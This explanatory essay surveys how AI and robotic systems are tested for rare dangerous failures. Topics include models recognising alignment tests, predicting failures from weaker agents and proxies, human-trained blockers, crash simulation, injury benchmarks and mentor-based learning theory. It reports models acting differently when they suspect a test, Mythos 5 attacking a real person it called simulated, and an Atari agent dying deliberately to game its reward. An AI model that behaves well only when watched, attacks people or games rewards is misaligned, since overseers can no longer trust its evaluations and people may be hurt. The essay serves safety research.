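Ten clean runs make the dangerous hypothesis very hard to believe if the model never recognises the test, but a clean record of any length is no evidence if it always does. The table overstates the evidence in intermediate cases because the runs aren't independent. A model that recognises one simulated challenge will probably recognise the next if both contain the same giveaway.

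A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily dangerous, and the experiment can't rule out that Opus 5.5 would behave just as well without that suspicion. Researchers can't solve the problem by counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but others could reflect a suspicion that never appeared in its reasoning.

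Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, since it may take risks that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be in a real network.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting a model's attacks as important evidence of danger even when the model recognises that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming that the person was simulated, and OpenAI has found similar claims in 0.76% of its internal use of models. A model can therefore act on the belief that nothing is real outside tests as well as in them. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises, however, provides little reassurance.

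More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment built to resemble real use. None of the tested models could reliably tell its transcripts from real ones. That result dates from April 2026, and the scenarios covered only some of the situations a deployed model might meet. In the later investigation, OpenAI models' awareness of simulation rose with each generation from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, so testers would have to repeat the check for every new model.

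## Learning from other agents' failures, simulators and advice

Red-team datasets contain failures that people imagined and wrote down. A learner can also use failures that happened to other agents, real or simulated, and take advice from a person who recognises the danger. The learner then doesn't need to experience a disaster itself, but the failures or advice must cover the relevant hazard.

### Failures of weaker agents

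An agent that learns by trial and error fails often early in training and rarely at the end. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the early failures to find the late ones. One of their agents had to keep a simulated human body standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as training would still have had a 7% chance of finding no falls.

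For every training episode, the researchers recorded the starting pose, the stage of training and whether the body fell. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of a fall given the pose and the stage. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew many random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until it fell. Finding a failure this way typically took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For a second agent, which drove a simulated car, they typically found a crash in 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

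The network has to learn which starts are hard, but it doesn't have to know how often the finished agent fails. Suppose that

chance of failure = difficulty of the start × clumsiness of the agent

If an early version falls 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples of hard starts in the same number of episodes. An error in this factor multiplies every prediction by the same amount, so the ranking of the starts doesn't change. Retrying the starts that had caused falls in training worked less well. It typically took 10,000 episodes to find a fall, and for one agent it found none, probably because the agent had learned to handle those poses.

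Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose starting conditions for importance sampling. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 when starting conditions were chosen at random. The reduction is smaller than in the search because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

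The researchers say the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures are unrelated to the earlier ones. Suppose a beginner never drives fast enough to leave the road on a humpback bridge, but a more skilled driver does. A predictor trained on the beginner's driving will rate the bridge as safe, so the search will rarely test it. The researchers suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But random tests will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million trips.

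### Correcting a cheap substitute

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, let a simulator or a related system play the part of the weaker agent. They call this substitute the proxy, and they use a few tests of the real target to check how far its failures carry over. The predicted danger of a scenario is

average of (target prediction − β × proxy result) + β × average of extra proxy results

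where both averages cover similar scenarios, and the target prediction comes from a network trained on the target tests so far. The factor β depends on how closely the two systems' results are correlated. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy has no influence.

With plenty of proxy runs, a correlation of ρ lowers the variance of this estimate by a fraction ρ². In a driving task, the correlation among failures was only about 0.15, which implies a reduction of about 2%, and the proxy helped little. In a task of spotting vehicles in photographs, the proxy was a set of computer-generated copies of the scenes. The correlation was about 0.5, which implies a reduction of about 25%, and the proxy raised the share of failures that the network recognised from 18% to 49%.

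The method also favours scenarios unlike those already tested, so that it doesn't keep finding the same fault. It found up to twice as many failures as rival methods with the same number of target tests. In some of these failures, a robot arm picked up a can in the proxy but dropped or missed it in the target. Testing only the scenarios that failed in the proxy would not have found them. However, the target for the arm was a second simulator, so this result doesn't show how well the method would find failures on a real arm.

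*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a search for failures in commercial driving software, which crashes far less often than standard driver models. The main patterns extracted from these failures reproduced collisions in the same scenarios and in similar ones, which gives some support to the idea that failures carry over to similar scenarios. This evidence covers only known faults in familiar settings, and the search still needs better ways to avoid settling on one kind of failure.

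Finding failures this way is harmless in a simulator, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures in a real system may be dangerous, even during an evaluation.

### A person who blocks the disaster

A human overseer can supply examples of disasters without letting any happen. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker took over from the person permanently.

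The researchers chose one catastrophe for each game. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defences. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none and still played well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

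In the third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, which was harder to prevent because the character can die in many ways. Agents can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another version, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, deaths fell to 1 in 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

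Penalties alone could not replace the Blocker. When the researchers penalised an agent for catastrophes but did not block them, the agent never stopped causing them. Their tests in Pong suggest that it kept forgetting what it had learned. An agent that avoids disasters stops seeing examples of them, and further training can overwrite the earlier learning. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between 1 in a billion and 30%.

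The cost in human time follows from a simple formula:

time = seconds per decision × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take 2,667 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to teach a simple rule. Because a person has to watch a safer agent for longer, Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, or calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory.

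The overseer also has to recognise the danger while there is still time to prevent it. The researchers chose only catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment. An overseer could not help if a lorry were already too close to a fallen tree to stop.

Later systems automate more of the overseer's work. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses a separate safety policy, trained beforehand, that takes control when it detects danger. The best policy allowed no mistakes in three runs, and the worst allowed more than 25. In a pole-balancing task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. The safety policy seemed to have had little training in those states. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand control back, but keeps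 a person as a backstop.

### Simulated crashes

A simulator can produce as many crashes as an engineer wants, but they may be unlike real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that two earlier crash generators mostly had the other car accelerate into the collision. In real crashes, drivers usually brake as the impact approaches. A driving system could do badly against cars that accelerate into it and still cope with ordinary drivers' mistakes.

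The CrashSim system starts from recordings of uneventful city driving. A model that reads images and text picks a possible conflict in the scene, guided by national statistics on how often each type of crash occurs. CrashSim then looks up a real crash of that type and copies its timing, including when the driver noticed the danger and when they reacted. This timing steers a traffic generator trained on ordinary driving. A small library of real crashes is enough because the generator doesn't have to learn from them directly.

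The generated crashes resembled recorded ones more closely than the two earlier systems' crashes did, both in how drivers behaved before impact and in the mix of crash types. The researchers then ran five driving systems on over 4,000 generated crash and near-crash scenarios. The systems differed more clearly on these scenarios than on ordinary scenes. The scenarios are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but these comparisons don't show that a system's score predicts how often it would crash on a real road.

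Matching the statistics and the library more closely also makes CrashSim less likely to produce a type of crash that is missing from both. Its scenes consist of road layouts and the movements of road users, so they can't include a crash that begins when a camera system misidentifies a painted wall as open road.

More simulation doesn't help with a hazard that nobody put into the simulator. In the earlier two-bridge example, a million safe crossings in a simulator without the lion would be no evidence that the real bridge is safe.

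### Tests built from hospital records

Written accounts can describe accidents that no programmer would think of simulating. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models that might control robots understand everyday dangers. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built part of it from American emergency department records of 338,265 injuries in 2023 (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). One record describes a mother who gave her ten-year-old a spoonful of synthetic dye instead of medicine.

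A language model turned such records into scenes from just before the injury, told by the victim or a bystander, and added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. The researchers gave extra weight to rarer injuries so that cuts and falls wouldn't crowd out poisonings. To make questions harder, a language model could add a fact that reversed the right answer. The two models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, judged about 90% of the actions correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Some questions are too easy because the wording gives away the answer, as with the action "Forget to use the guard" for someone slicing carrots.

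In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, arguing that waiting for robots to cause accidents would yield little data and do great harm to people. In September 2025, the leading models named the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a best score of 74%. When the scene was a generated video instead of text, accuracy in recognising the risk dropped by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

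A robot also has to act in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury was off by no more than half a second in 56% of the videos. The researchers had dropped videos if human raters disagreed about that moment, so the hardest cases may be missing. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following don't adequately measure whether a model understands a hazard. Their benchmark therefore includes 540 tasks that unfold over time, as well as 1,092 about a single moment.

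Hospital records are also a selected sample, since they leave out people who died at home without reaching an emergency department. Like other collections of incidents, they can't be used to calculate a harm rate. They mostly describe injuries involving ordinary objects, so a danger that only a robot creates, such as a grip strong enough to break a wrist, will hardly appear in them until robots have hurt people.

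### Why a learner may have to ask

A learner without a record of other agents' failures, a simulator or an overseer has to discover dangers by trial and error. This can't work reliably if a mistake is permanent. Suppose a learner must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to lasting ruin. If it picks the first with probability p, its chance of ruin is p when the first action is the bad one and 1 − p when the second is. The larger of these is at least 50% for any learning method, because the learner has no evidence about which action is bad before it chooses.

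*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways around this problem. Most theories of learning assume that the learner can recover from any error. Others give the learner some knowledge in advance, such as a policy that is certain to be safe. The third approach is to give the learner outside help.

However, help alone is not enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a learner that faces a long series of situations and can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner never finds out how dangerous an action was. Its score is the probability of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

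Suppose a medical system gives each patient one of two drugs, and a blood reading between 0 and 1 determines which is safe. The range divides into narrow bands, and knowing the safe drug in one band doesn't help predict the safe drug in the next. The wrong drug is harmless at the edge of a band and most dangerous in the middle. The system can ask a mentor, who always chooses correctly, about only a small share of patients.

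With a million patients, 10,000 equal bands and 1,000 questions, the system can learn the right drug for at most a tenth of the bands. It has to guess for the rest, so it gives about 450,000 patients the wrong drug. If the risk of death changes by at most 0.01 when the reading changes by 0.01, the wrong drug kills at most 1 patient in 20,000 in the middle of a band, and 1 in 40,000 on average. At that average rate, about 11 patients die, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 77,000.

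| Patients | Questions | Bands | Expected deaths | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 0.001% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 112 | Practically 0 |

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's impossibility theorem generalises this example. If the learner asks the mentor about a share of situations that shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer, then in some problems the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one. This holds even if the learner knows in advance every reading it will meet and how quickly the danger can change.

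### How much the learner has to ask

The problem becomes manageable if the mentor follows a simple enough rule. Suppose the system is told that the first drug is safe below some cutoff and the second above it, but not where the cutoff is. It can ask the mentor about any reading between the highest for which the mentor chose the first drug and the lowest for which they chose the second. With random readings and a cutoff in the middle, it will ask roughly 27 times in a million patients and never give the wrong drug. But if the first drug is also deadly at very low readings, the system may never ask about them.

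The algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' first paper handles more complicated rules. It keeps a list of rules the mentor might be following, asks the mentor at random moments, and gives less weight to rules that disagree with the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also checks before acting whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation, and asks if not. With a million patients and one blood reading, the algorithm asks at random about 10% of the time, and "similar" means within 0.0001.

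The similarity check depends on local generalisation, the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation would be nearly as safe in a similar one as the mentor's own choice there. The follow-up gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped between those widths, the learner would need a measure of similarity that treated the two spots as different. The algorithm also assumes that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class of rules that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless.

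Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the share of situations in which the learner asks go to zero as the series gets longer. If n numbers describe each situation and T is the length of the series, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The follow-up has a better bound on questions, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), but a slightly weaker bound on regret. The table shows how many times longer the series must be for each bound on the share of questions to fall tenfold.

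| Numbers describing each situation | First algorithm | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10²² |

These are worst-case limits, so a real learner might ask for advice far less often. Still, the limits offer no useful assurance for a robot whose surroundings take hundreds of numbers to describe. The theorems show that a learner can become both safe and independent, but not that it will do so in a practical amount of time.

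The follow-up also covers learners that must both earn rewards and avoid catastrophe, in settings without resets where some mistakes are permanent. With a mentor's help, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the learner asks questions less often over time.

In both papers the guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole series, the learner eventually will too. For example, a mentor who doesn't know that two drugs are deadly together will recommend the pair, and after enough such answers the learner will stop asking about it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.
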